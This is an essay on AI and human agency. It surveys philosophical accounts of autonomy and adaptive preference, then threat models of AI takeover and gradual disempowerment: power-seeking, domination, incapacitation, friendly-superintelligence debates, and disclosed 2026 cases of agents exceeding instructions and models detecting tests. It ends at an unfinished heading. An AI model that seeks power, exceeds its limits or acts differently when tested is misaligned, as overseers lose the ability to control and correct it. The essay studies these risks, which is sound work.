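# Advanced AI and human agency: what people could lose and how the losses compare

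## What human agency consists of

Human agency is the capacity to choose aims and bring about results through one's own actions. Philosophers mostly study it as one part of personal autonomy, which means acting on beliefs, values and reasons that are one's own, with real options to choose from. Both ideas have become central to debates about general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and includes large language models and the agents built on them. People now give these systems work that used to involve their own judgment, such as weighing options, drafting letters and deciding what to do about a difficult relative. Whether people lose any agency as a result depends partly on how the systems behave and partly on what agency they had to begin with.

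A person might have an AI assistant draft her public comment on a plan to clear a local forest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to distinguish three things that can go wrong. The assistant may lead her to believe falsely that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she may have the facts right but be persuaded, without noticing any pressure, that economic needs override environmental protection, so that the value judgment is not her own. Or she may understand what the forest is and want to protect it, but let the assistant write the comment because she has no time. If she then submits a draft that misstates her position, her action does not express her values. The same distinctions apply whatever the person's politics, so a supporter of the development whom an assistant quietly pressured into defending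 the forest would also have made a value judgment that was not his own.

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they suffer from any of these failures, and they looked for signs of potential disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Their definition covers outcomes rather than capacities, so the woman with the botched comment counts as disempowered to some extent even though she can still write one herself next time. It also takes a person's situation as given, so a prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts from his own values counts as empowered within them, however little he can do. This definition is sensible for researchers who could see only single conversations. But agency is a capacity that depends a good deal on the situation, so a fuller account has to include both people's capacities and their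 situations.

### The inside and the outside of autonomy

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Carina Prunkl splits autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. She has agency when she can act on them, which implies that she has meaningful options.

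Besides authenticity, autonomy requires certain mental capacities, called competence conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists among these rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating pathologies and systematic self-deception. Philosophers usually set the conditions low enough for most adults to meet, because responsibility, equal political standing, and protection from interference for one's own good all depend on meeting them. Among people who meet them, autonomy still comes in degrees, and a person can lack it in only one part of life. For example, an addicted smoker may lack autonomy over smoking but govern the rest of his life well enough.

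Agency is the external half, and the freedoms and opportunities it requires depend more on law, money and other people than on anything in the person's head. In the forest case, the false belief and the borrowed judgment are failures of authenticity. The botched comment is a failure of agency, since she decided one thing and something else happened. It would also be a failure of agency if her comment were accurate but the council had no procedure for considering objections. On Prunkl's account, the prisoner's confinement is a failure of agency too, and his ability to think clearly does not make up for it.

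Prunkl draws this distinction for a practical reason. Policy documents describe both preventing manipulative online content and giving passengers authority over driverless cars as protecting human autonomy, but rules for the first do nothing to guarantee the second. The distinction is not always clear. If people routinely outsource decisions to AI, they might lose the competence to make them. Prunkl counts this as a loss of agency, although competence is normally an internal condition. Someone who can no longer judge her own finances has probably lost something on both sides of the distinction.

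### People who defer willingly

The woman in the forest case would object if she learned what had happened. People who gladly hand over their judgment are a harder case. *AI as IA* (2025), a text on using AI to augment human thinking, describes a man named Theodore who carries a moral AI adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. If he only delegated his investments to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, he would deserve no criticism. Accepting moral advice without question is more troubling, and accounts of autonomy differ on whether the problem is a lack of autonomy.

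The dominant accounts since the 1970s are procedural. They hold that a desire is one's own because of how one came to have it or one's attitude towards it, regardless of its content. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 version is based on desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Pomona College lecture notes on Frankfurt's paper explain the difference through his example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition to act on it. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers adopted his view as a model of autonomy,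 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On that model, a person is autonomous when she wholeheartedly identifies with the desire she acts on.

Theodore passes easily if he wholeheartedly wants his adviser's verdicts to move him. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length, is a well-known precedent. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. When she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund observed that Frankfurt's view makes her autonomous, because she seems so unambivalent about deferring to him. Many readers take this as a reason to doubt the view.

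On this view, a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the approval of it, and the victim would still count as autonomous. Requiring the approval to be authentic too leads to an endless regress, because each approval would need a further one above it. Marilyn Friedman added that the higher-order desire can be the less authentic of the two. She imagined a woman, brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. It is far from obvious that her wish to be obedient should prevail. Theodore may likewise feel a flash of irritation at the adviser and wish he didn't, and that irritation may be the last part of the arrangement that is really his.

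Gerald Dworkin and John Christman tried to repair the procedural approach by looking at how the endorsement came about. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) kept identification but required that the process of identifying meet procedural constraints. He later dropped the explicit demand for identification and defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept or try to change them. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that any values are compatible with autonomy on this approach, so long as one accepts them on one's own. Theodore's devotion would therefore not count as autonomous if the company behind the adviser had cultivated it by manipulation. If nobody manipulated him, it would count, provided he can still step back and wonder whether he wants to live like this.

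Christman's test concerns how a person came to have a desire. The desire is authentic if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting critically on that history, meaning that she would neither judge the desire negatively nor have negative feelings about it. Suppose Theodore began to defer during a lonely year in which the adviser flattered him. He might look back on that with gratitude or disgust, and on Christman's view his reaction determines whether his desire to defer is authentic, as long as nothing distorts his reflection. That condition is hard for Theodore to meet, because he would probably ask the adviser, whose answer could distort his reflection.

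Critics of procedural accounts think that a person can reflect without distortion on how she came to a preference and still fail to see that it is not autonomous. Paul Benson describes a student who excels at her work and has many friends but feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look. She has internalized the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them. Substantive accounts address such cases by building values into autonomy itself. Strong versions rule out certain preferences because of their content, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave or subservient, however she arrived at the preference. Weak versions require some attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect or trust in one's own judgment, but do not restrict the content of preferences directly.

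On a strong account, Theodore is not autonomous if his deference amounts to subservience. On a weak account, it depends on why he defers. He keeps his self-respect if he thinks the adviser knows more about contract law, but not if he thinks his own conscience is worth nothing. Two other views don't fit neatly into either camp. Westlund holds that autonomy is a disposition to answer for one's commitments when others challenge them, so Theodore's autonomy depends on whether he can offer a critic anything beyond the adviser's own reasons. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires practical control over the important affairs of one's life, and that someone can lose it without any change in his psychology. On her view, a feudal serf lacked autonomy whatever he felt about his lord, and Theodore's autonomy depends on whether he can put the phone away and still run his life.

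The usual objection to strong substantive accounts, including Oshana's, is that they reserve the word "autonomous" for ways of life that the theorist approves of. Autonomy normally protects people from interference for their own good, so if willing deference never counts as autonomous, a government or an AI company has an argument for overruling the people who choose it. That seems a serious drawback, and the two-part account of autonomy makes it possible to mostly avoid it. Much of what worries Oshana is a lack of power and options, which Prunkl would count as a loss of agency without judging whether the person's values are really hers. The student with the fashion magazines remains a difficult case for every account.

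A person can defer to others without losing agency. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that a person may choose deference, even submission, as long as she was competent and authorised it when it began or authorises it as it continues. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She has delegated a task without giving up any autonomy, because she did it voluntarily and knew what she was agreeing to. If she had no time and no alternative, she would be dependent on John. But everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity, and Prunkl thinks we should ask whether a given dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only when it leads to distorted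 beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions at odds with the person's values. Theodore is at greater risk of all three than Sarah is, because he has stopped checking.

### Why satisfaction does not prove autonomy

Asking people whether they are happy with the help they get is not a reliable way to find out whether they have lost anything, because wants adjust to circumstances. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a 1983 book, called this adaptive preference formation and used it against utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he would never have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025)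 recalls a version of this argument that was applied to real people, the claim that there was no reason to free a slave who was happy.

It is hard to say what is wrong with the fox, because people often adjust their hopes to their prospects, and often wisely. Elster wanted to condemn the fox while approving of what he called character planning, in which someone recognizes the limits of her options and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considered the ways Elster might have drawn this distinction and found none adequate. The fox's change of heart can't be faulted for having causes, since character planning has them too, or for being unconscious, since hunger also arises unconsciously and doesn't threaten autonomy. Perhaps the fox goes wrong because his drives shape his preference, whereas a planner's considered higher-order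 preferences would shape hers. But that explanation relies on the hierarchical model, so Friedman's example of the woman and the dishes is a problem for it too.

Colburn's own answer is that the influence on the fox is covert, meaning that the fox must be unaware of what explains his preference. He cannot think "I find these sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. But a woman who takes up chess after an injury stops her from running can know why she did so and still like chess just as much. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it gives a test for other cases, which is whether the preference survives once the person is told the explanation.

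Prunkl expects recommendation systems to produce adapted preferences, since they select in advance the options people see. Assistants could do so less visibly. Suppose an assistant writes someone's letters for a year, and she then notices that writing no longer interests her. She may have learned something about herself, or she may have stopped wanting to do what she can no longer do well, and she would be equally satisfied either way. Prunkl therefore holds that observing what users do cannot show whether a system manipulates them, and that researchers need to find out whether users endorse their decisions when given the chance to reflect on them critically.

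Contentment is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. Friedman argued that even a woman who stays in an abusive marriage out of religious conviction can be acting autonomously, if those convictions are what she most deeply cares about. But Friedman also thought that coercive conditions make her choices a less reliable guide to what she cares about. A satisfied user may be autonomous or may, like the fox, have stopped wanting what was out of reach, and researchers cannot tell which from a satisfaction score.

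### Agency, free will, the feeling of control, and skill

People can have agency without autonomy. Suppose an AI assistant has talked someone into valuing growth above everything, and he then runs a brilliant campaign to clear a forest. He chooses targets and meets them, but he lacks authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares such a person to a political leader who holds office without real power, because his decisions are formally his own but something else governs them.

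Free will is the control over one's choices that is usually thought necessary for being responsible for them, and theories of it differ widely. Frankfurt's example of the willing addict shows that a person can have agency without free will. The addict is delighted to be addicted, and he sets out to get the drug and takes it. In Frankfurt's terms he acts freely, but his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he approved of it. The philosopher Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. The prisoner may be the reverse case, with very little agency but all the free will Frankfurt describes, if the desires that move him are the ones he wants to be moved by and he could have made others prevail.

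The sense of agency is the feeling of being the cause of one's actions. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing and sees the lights change has the feeling without the control. Mun et al. (2026), in *AI-Mediated Self*, a review of research on human-computer interaction, distinguish the erosion of material autonomy, where automation removes people from consequential decisions, from the manipulation of perceived autonomy. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), having the final choice over whether to use something an AI made does not in itself give a user control over the action it carries out. Someone who skims a draft comment and sends it may still feel entirely in charge. People can also have control without feeling it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which people who published text ghostwritten by AI reported a weaker sense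 of ownership over it, even though they chose to publish it and it appeared. Ownership of a text, however, is not quite the same as a sense of agency.

Skill is the ability to do a task well oneself. Someone who never learned to drive still has agency if she can take a taxi to wherever she has decided to go, while a fine carpenter in a cell with no tools has a skill he cannot use. In some areas of life, though, acting for oneself largely consists in using one's own expertise. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, call self-governed action within such an area domain-specific autonomy. A doctor might gradually lose this autonomy in diagnosing patients while keeping full control of her life at home.

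Many writers on AI use "agency" to mean the whole of autonomy. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, counts "sourcehood" as part of it, meaning the extent to which the user is the ultimate source of her actions. That is close to what Prunkl calls authenticity. *When History Overrides Intent* introduces agency and autonomy together, as both concerning people's capacity to exercise control and pursue goals they endorse. This broad usage confuses arguments because a single word for both agency and authenticity makes it hard to describe cases where one rises and the other falls. For example, an assistant can make a person much more effective while distorting what she wants, which raises her agency and lowers her authenticity in the same conversation.

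General-purpose AI could reduce agency, in the narrow sense or the broad one, in several ways:

- AI replaces people in running the economy, government and culture, and they lose influence over society.
- Assistants that follow instructions still narrow the range of options that people consider or can use.
- Assistants distort people's beliefs and value judgments, or act for them in ways that do not fit their values.
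- Systems that predict people's choices allow others to pre-empt or steer those choices.
- People lose, or never acquire, the skills they need to judge and act for themselves.

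## How AI could take control of society away from people

People can keep their own values and skills and still lose their say over their society. Writers on AI describe two main ways this could happen. In a takeover, AI systems seize power. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions hand work and decisions over to AI because it performs better or costs less, until human wishes have little effect on what happens. Both would mostly be losses of agency in Prunkl's narrow sense, because they take away options and influence, although gradual disempowerment might also change what people want. A small group of people could also use AI to seize power from everyone else, which complicates the arguments about both scenarios.

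### What people would lose in a takeover

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is that power, in forms such as money, land and computers, helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that pursues goals has a reason to acquire it. Such systems may one day be more capable than people and outnumber them, and by then people may have put them in charge of weapons and markets. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include any respect for human flourishing. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) grants most of this for the sake of argument, although he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He asks what a takeover would mean for people, a question that others had largely neglected.

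People don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, because there are two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and nobody can gain it illegitimately without someone else being subjected to it. Power-to is the ability to do things, and one party can gain it without making anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and her patients can do more with their lives too. The argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, so it doesn't follow directly that people would lose anything. Anyone who claims they would has to explain how, and the explanation differs for the three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

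Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and the coach works for their good, so this isn't domination. An AI system that controlled people for its own ends would dominate them. It might have reason to control them because their labour was useful, or because people who were free to act might switch it off or build a competitor. But these reasons apply only in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people. A very strong one could do the work better itself, and people would pose little threat to it. AI might pass through this zone as it improves, or any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to have these reasons.

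To have a reason to attack people, an AI system would have to find force more effective than trade. Countries often buy what other countries produce instead of seizing it, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. An AI system that attacked people would face retaliation from them and from any AI systems they still controlled, so it might do better to hire people. Employers and lenders can also wield power over people, but anyone who argues that AI would dominate people by economic means has to explain how, which takes a longer argument.

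Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worthwhile to do. AI could have power over people without incapacitating them. A system might employ them on decent terms and protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies out of their hands, as governments already do. The danger to daily life comes mainly from systems with what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more resources and may treat even minor human interference as an obstacle, whereas one that has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute has no use for the world's farmland. The first system could ruin people's lives just by taking the resources they live on, so this argument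 doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known version, the AI could even use the atoms in people's bodies for something else.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It requires that no human process has much influence, so a world under one human dictator wouldn't qualify. Disenfranchisement too depends mostly on AI systems having broadly-scoped goals, since a system with a small task has no reason to run civilisation. But people could be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines them keeping Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way, perhaps because the systems care about people a little, or because people have weapons that would make Earth not worth seizing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares such an outcome to how humans might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.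 Humans probably wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources, but they wouldn't consult them about how to run the world.

Bales ends with ten claims about AI systems' goals, their abilities and the world around them that underlie the case for disempowerment. Not all of them have to be true, and mild disempowerment requires much less than the radical kind, in which AI leaves people with almost nothing. Radical disempowerment would require AI systems to be able to take nearly all resources and to have goals that gave them a reason to. Bales concludes that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have a relatively strong case if their assumptions about AI are right, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

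Others are much more confident. In *The Problem*, which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Their argument that AI won't stop at human level looks strong. They point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, and AI's progress in other fields since Bales wrote also supports them. However, progress in ability is much weaker evidence that AI systems will have goals of unlimited scope, or that they would do better by force than by trade. Philosophers still disagree about these questions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems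 will form goals that conflict with human ones, while Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they haven't shown that powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity.

### Whether a friendly superintelligence would leave people free

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have taken this as a reason to make sure that superintelligent AI is friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not fix what is wrong with being a pet, because even a dog with a kind owner is free only as long as the owner allows it.

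Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. A party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's idea to present-day AI, quotes his point that open doors aren't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can close them more or less without consequence. Isaiah Berlin's "negative liberty", by contrast, requires only that nobody actually interferes. By that standard, a serf whose lord always leaves him alone is free, but Pettit would say he isn't, because the lord could still interfere.

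On Pettit's view, a government can tax people without dominating them if it has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when they aren't convinced. In Sparrow's phrase, its power must be "hostage to reason". A friendly AI might justify itself very well, since it could consult everyone, weigh what they said and carry out what they decided. But the people who worry about superintelligence also believe that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so in the end only its own wishes would restrain it. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people stretches our intuitions about freedom, but he still thinks it would dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and making its goals permanent would also preserve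 any mistake in them about people's interests.

This argument needs fewer assumptions than the others about takeover. It requires only that the AI be so powerful that nobody can keep it in check, whether or not it has broadly-scoped goals, human labour is useful to it, or force works better than trade. Bales agrees that domination in this sense, as a mere ability, would plausibly follow if AI became as powerful as he assumes, so he focuses on domination that AI actually exercises. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider researching AI at all.

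Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, because he could interfere in people's choices at will and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God doesn't exist, however good he would be. Some readers will happily accept that conclusion, and the comparison alone is unlikely to persuade them.

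Luck has a better argument, which doesn't depend on God. In one imagined future, people use a superintelligent AI to transform themselves, grow decadent and fearful, and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. The AI can't act against their interests, so they succeed. In another, people do the same until the AI stops them. The AI dominates people in the second future, but that future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be as free as possible, but not so free that nothing could stop them when there is good reason to. He draws an everyday parallel with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

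Luck doesn't deny that a friendly AI would dominate people and make them less free, only that this must be bad. He seems right about that. But the case for such an AI then depends on whether it would interfere only for the right reasons, and Luck himself isn't particularly confident that it would. On the philosophers' conception that he uses, God's goodness follows from his other properties. An AI's goodness would have to come from its developers' work, and if they got it wrong, nobody would be able to correct it. The comparison with parents can also support limiting an AI's power. Gheaus asks parents to uphold the least dominating arrangement they can, and children grow up. By the same standard, an AI that people could still switch off would be preferable to one they couldn't, unless the second prevented a great deal more harm.

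### Why societies serve the people in them

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no AI system seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people's interests fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people control them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people to work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. Nobody designed this second safeguard, and it has held for so long that it is easy to overlook.

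Firms need workers, so they have to pay them. The workers spend their wages on food, housing and films they like, which gives other firms a reason to produce those things. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Cultures need people to carry them on, so a creed that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would tend to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes mostly critical of Kulveit and colleagues, praises this last point in particular, since a culture AI could sustain would not have that limit.

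AI removes the need for people gradually. Once it can do a job better and more cheaply, an employer who keeps human staff loses business to one who doesn't, and a ministry that insists on human judgment looks slow beside one that has automated. Each decision to replace someone may be sensible on its own, and nobody has to intend the overall result. People's deliberate control then weakens, because a strike by workers nobody needs has no force. Institutions also lose their practical reasons for looking after people. Where incentives are already bad for people, such as the rewards for keeping them looking at a screen, AI may act on those incentives more effectively than human employees did.

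### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

In a hypothetical country, taxes on people's wages and spending bring in 80% of the state's revenue, and taxes on companies bring in the rest. If half the population stops working and spending in protest, the state loses about 40% of its revenue, so the government has to negotiate. Even when no one is protesting, the government has a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they then earn more and pay more tax.

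Then AI takes over most of the work. Twenty years later, people's wages and spending bring in 10 of every 100 the treasury collects, and AI companies bring in 90. The same protest would now cost the treasury 5. A new hospital used to pay for part of itself through healthier workers, but now it is only an expense, while a power station for data centres brings in money. The politicians may be as decent as before, but they have lost a financial reason to treat people well that didn't depend on their decency.

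The state's need for soldiers used to protect people too. Governments needed police and troops to clear a crowd from a square. Many of them had relatives in the crowd, and rulers have fallen because their troops wouldn't fire. Automated forces would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Civil servants could also refuse an order, delay it or tell a newspaper about it, but the AI systems that replaced them might do none of these things. Elections could continue throughout, and people might well think of their country as a democracy.

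There is a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources rather than on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use to replace lost revenue from workers, makes this comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. The corrected comparison fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better, because it shows that people can be comfortable without having much influence. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it hasn't faced the situation in the example either.

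People who lose influence in one part of society usually try to regain it through another. Workers with little bargaining power vote for labour laws, and voters whom the government ignores can strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process is hard to stop because losses in one part of society spread to the others. In the invented country, voters might demand that companies keep human staff, but the AI companies now pay for most of what the government does, so ministers listen to them first. The companies can also spend their profits on persuading the public that such rules are backward. If they succeed, the government drops the rules and the companies make more money. AI may also give the state new ways to influence what people think and do, which would make it harder for them to organise.

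People could start losing control before AI replaces anyone outright. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their teammates' judgment but the teams still win because they are more efficient, more and more of society's work will reflect values that nobody really holds.

Cultural losses may be especially hard to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people judge their culture by preferences they got from it. If AI gradually changes those preferences, people will want different things and will not feel that they have lost anything. Even assistants that do exactly what their users ask could have this effect. Boycotts, public consultations and elections would be of limited use against such changes, because they depend on somebody being dissatisfied. But the same argument would apply to any cultural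 change that people came to like, including the ones we now call progress.

### Whether owners, voters or AI representatives could keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI did all the work, the income would by default go to the people who owned the companies and the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because more computers can always supply more of them, and people could tax any wages above that cost. People with money would also keep a good deal of control over culture, because they would be paying for it.

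Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. One difficulty is that owners need a state to protect their property. In the invented country, a major shareholder in an AI company would still matter to the treasury, but someone with a small pension fund would not. Both would probably rely on AI to manage their investments and report on them, so their control would be limited by the quality of that information. Many people also own almost nothing.

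The critical notes accept much of this. Their author expects power to become extremely concentrated among people, but doubts that everyone would lose it unless developers had failed at alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Heads of government and of leading AI companies are few enough to make agreements with each other. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would get plenty of warning and have strong reason to act on it. The author guesses that all of humanity losing power despite technical success at alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes nearly the opposite view, that gradual disempowerment happens by default even if developers align AI with its users, because people will keep voluntarily giving it more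 power.

The notes also set out the strongest case the author could construct for everyone losing power, which the author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AI systems don't seek power but waste some resources on projects of no value to anyone. Firms that use these systems freely outcompete those that don't. People then adopt beliefs that excuse their behaviour, such as that an AI has a right to make paperclips if it likes, and they choose assistants that play down the danger. A minority still takes the danger seriously, but it invests less in AI and so controls less each year. This is a plausible enough account of how people rationalise what is profitable. However, it depends on AI staying somewhat misaligned for a long time, which the author thinks might be unstable because millions of capable AI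 systems would be working on alignment in the meantime.

For someone without capital, it makes little difference whether her influence passes to AI systems or to a few hundred owners, but the distinction matters more when deciding how to respond. Breaking up large fortunes would help if a few owners held that influence, but it wouldn't help much if AI systems were acting against everyone's wishes.

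Voters far outnumber owners, and they could vote for a share of the profits. *Position* recommends that governments pass the necessary taxes early, while they still have an incentive to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how votes might nevertheless stop mattering. Public outrage over the wrong issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, and with it the ability to challenge what AI decides. They keep their votes and formal authority but no longer hold the actual power. Each step is possible but not inevitable, and the last is the most doubtful, because people who couldn't run a power grid can still vote out a government that fails to keep the power on.

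*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People would have a way to restore it if elections could actually change the government and the government could actually overrule the companies. The voting objection is therefore a weak argument that people will keep their influence, but a much stronger one that they could regain it.

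Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most general objection, which is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario society slides towards disaster without any serious opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked movements, conflicts and reversals. He cites the historian Roland's remark that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because everyone withdraws their money, a widespread belief that AI is about to take people's power could set off resistance long before it does. The argument from competition gives some reason to doubt that resistance would succeed, since a country that held back might fall behind one that didn't. But Jedlička's objection doesn't depend on resistance succeeding, and he does show that a smooth,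 one-way decline is only one of many possible futures.

*Memetic Capture* partly answers him, because people can't resist a change they don't experience as a loss. But it concedes that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment, and they are likely to notice losing their wages. Gradual change also allows time to respond, as the critical notes observe, and AI itself might help by then. That is a reason for some optimism, provided that people still have enough power to respond when they finally agree there is a problem.

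People might also use AI to keep up with AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, AI delegates that would speak for individuals in processes too fast or complicated for them to follow. But a delegate that served someone else would make things worse. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised this worry about personal AI advisers, which companies or governments could use to manipulate the people being advised. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. However, a company may earn more by not honouring it. Even a loyal delegate might not be enough, because explaining exactly what a person wants doesn't help much when that person has nothing to bargain with.

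Some people would see no problem in any of this if AI governed well. The critical notes compare leaving major decisions to humans, once better AI is available, with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and warn that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. On this view, what matters is whether the decisions are good for people and what they would have wanted. If people could take control back, handing it over would be ordinary delegation, like Sarah's grocery shopping. If they couldn't, Sparrow would say that they had gradually acquired a master, and that even a kind master would leave them unfree. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may accept that, but she should recognise that she can't change her mind later.

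### What had happened by late 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had exceeded their instructions, some of them on other organisations' systems. These cases show that developers can't yet count on agents to stay within limits. But none of the agents gained lasting control of anything important, and unwanted actions in a particular task don't show that a system has the broadly-scoped goals in Bales's argument. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more often telling tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

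In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now, because AI agents can do many things but can't yet do them dependably. He contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which were in development for over a decade before opening fully to the public. By June 2026 the taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. They became reliable inside small, carefully chosen areas, and Skorburg expects that most ways of making other AI reliable will also involve rebuilding human work to suit it. This rebuilding worries him more than an AI rebellion does. It would also create the conditions for gradual disempowerment, since people would find it hard to take back work they had rearranged around AI.

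The early steps of that process are visible. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. According to Jedlička, a few large American companies with close ties to finance and government control leading AI research, while the Chinese state puts vast resources into its own research. This fits the prediction that power will be concentrated in a few people at least as well as the prediction that everyone will lose it. Jedlička's objection depends on public awareness, and there is some sign of that too. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October.

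The later steps are still forecasts. No government has replaced its taxpayers with AI companies or its army with machines, and nobody has observed a state neglecting its citizens because AI had made them unnecessary. The case that this will happen rests on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons with oil states. A large and lasting fall in the share of public revenue that comes from people's work would be early evidence for the forecast. It would be good evidence against the forecast if governments kept serving people just as well after such a fall.

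## How an assistant that follows instructions can still narrow a person's choices

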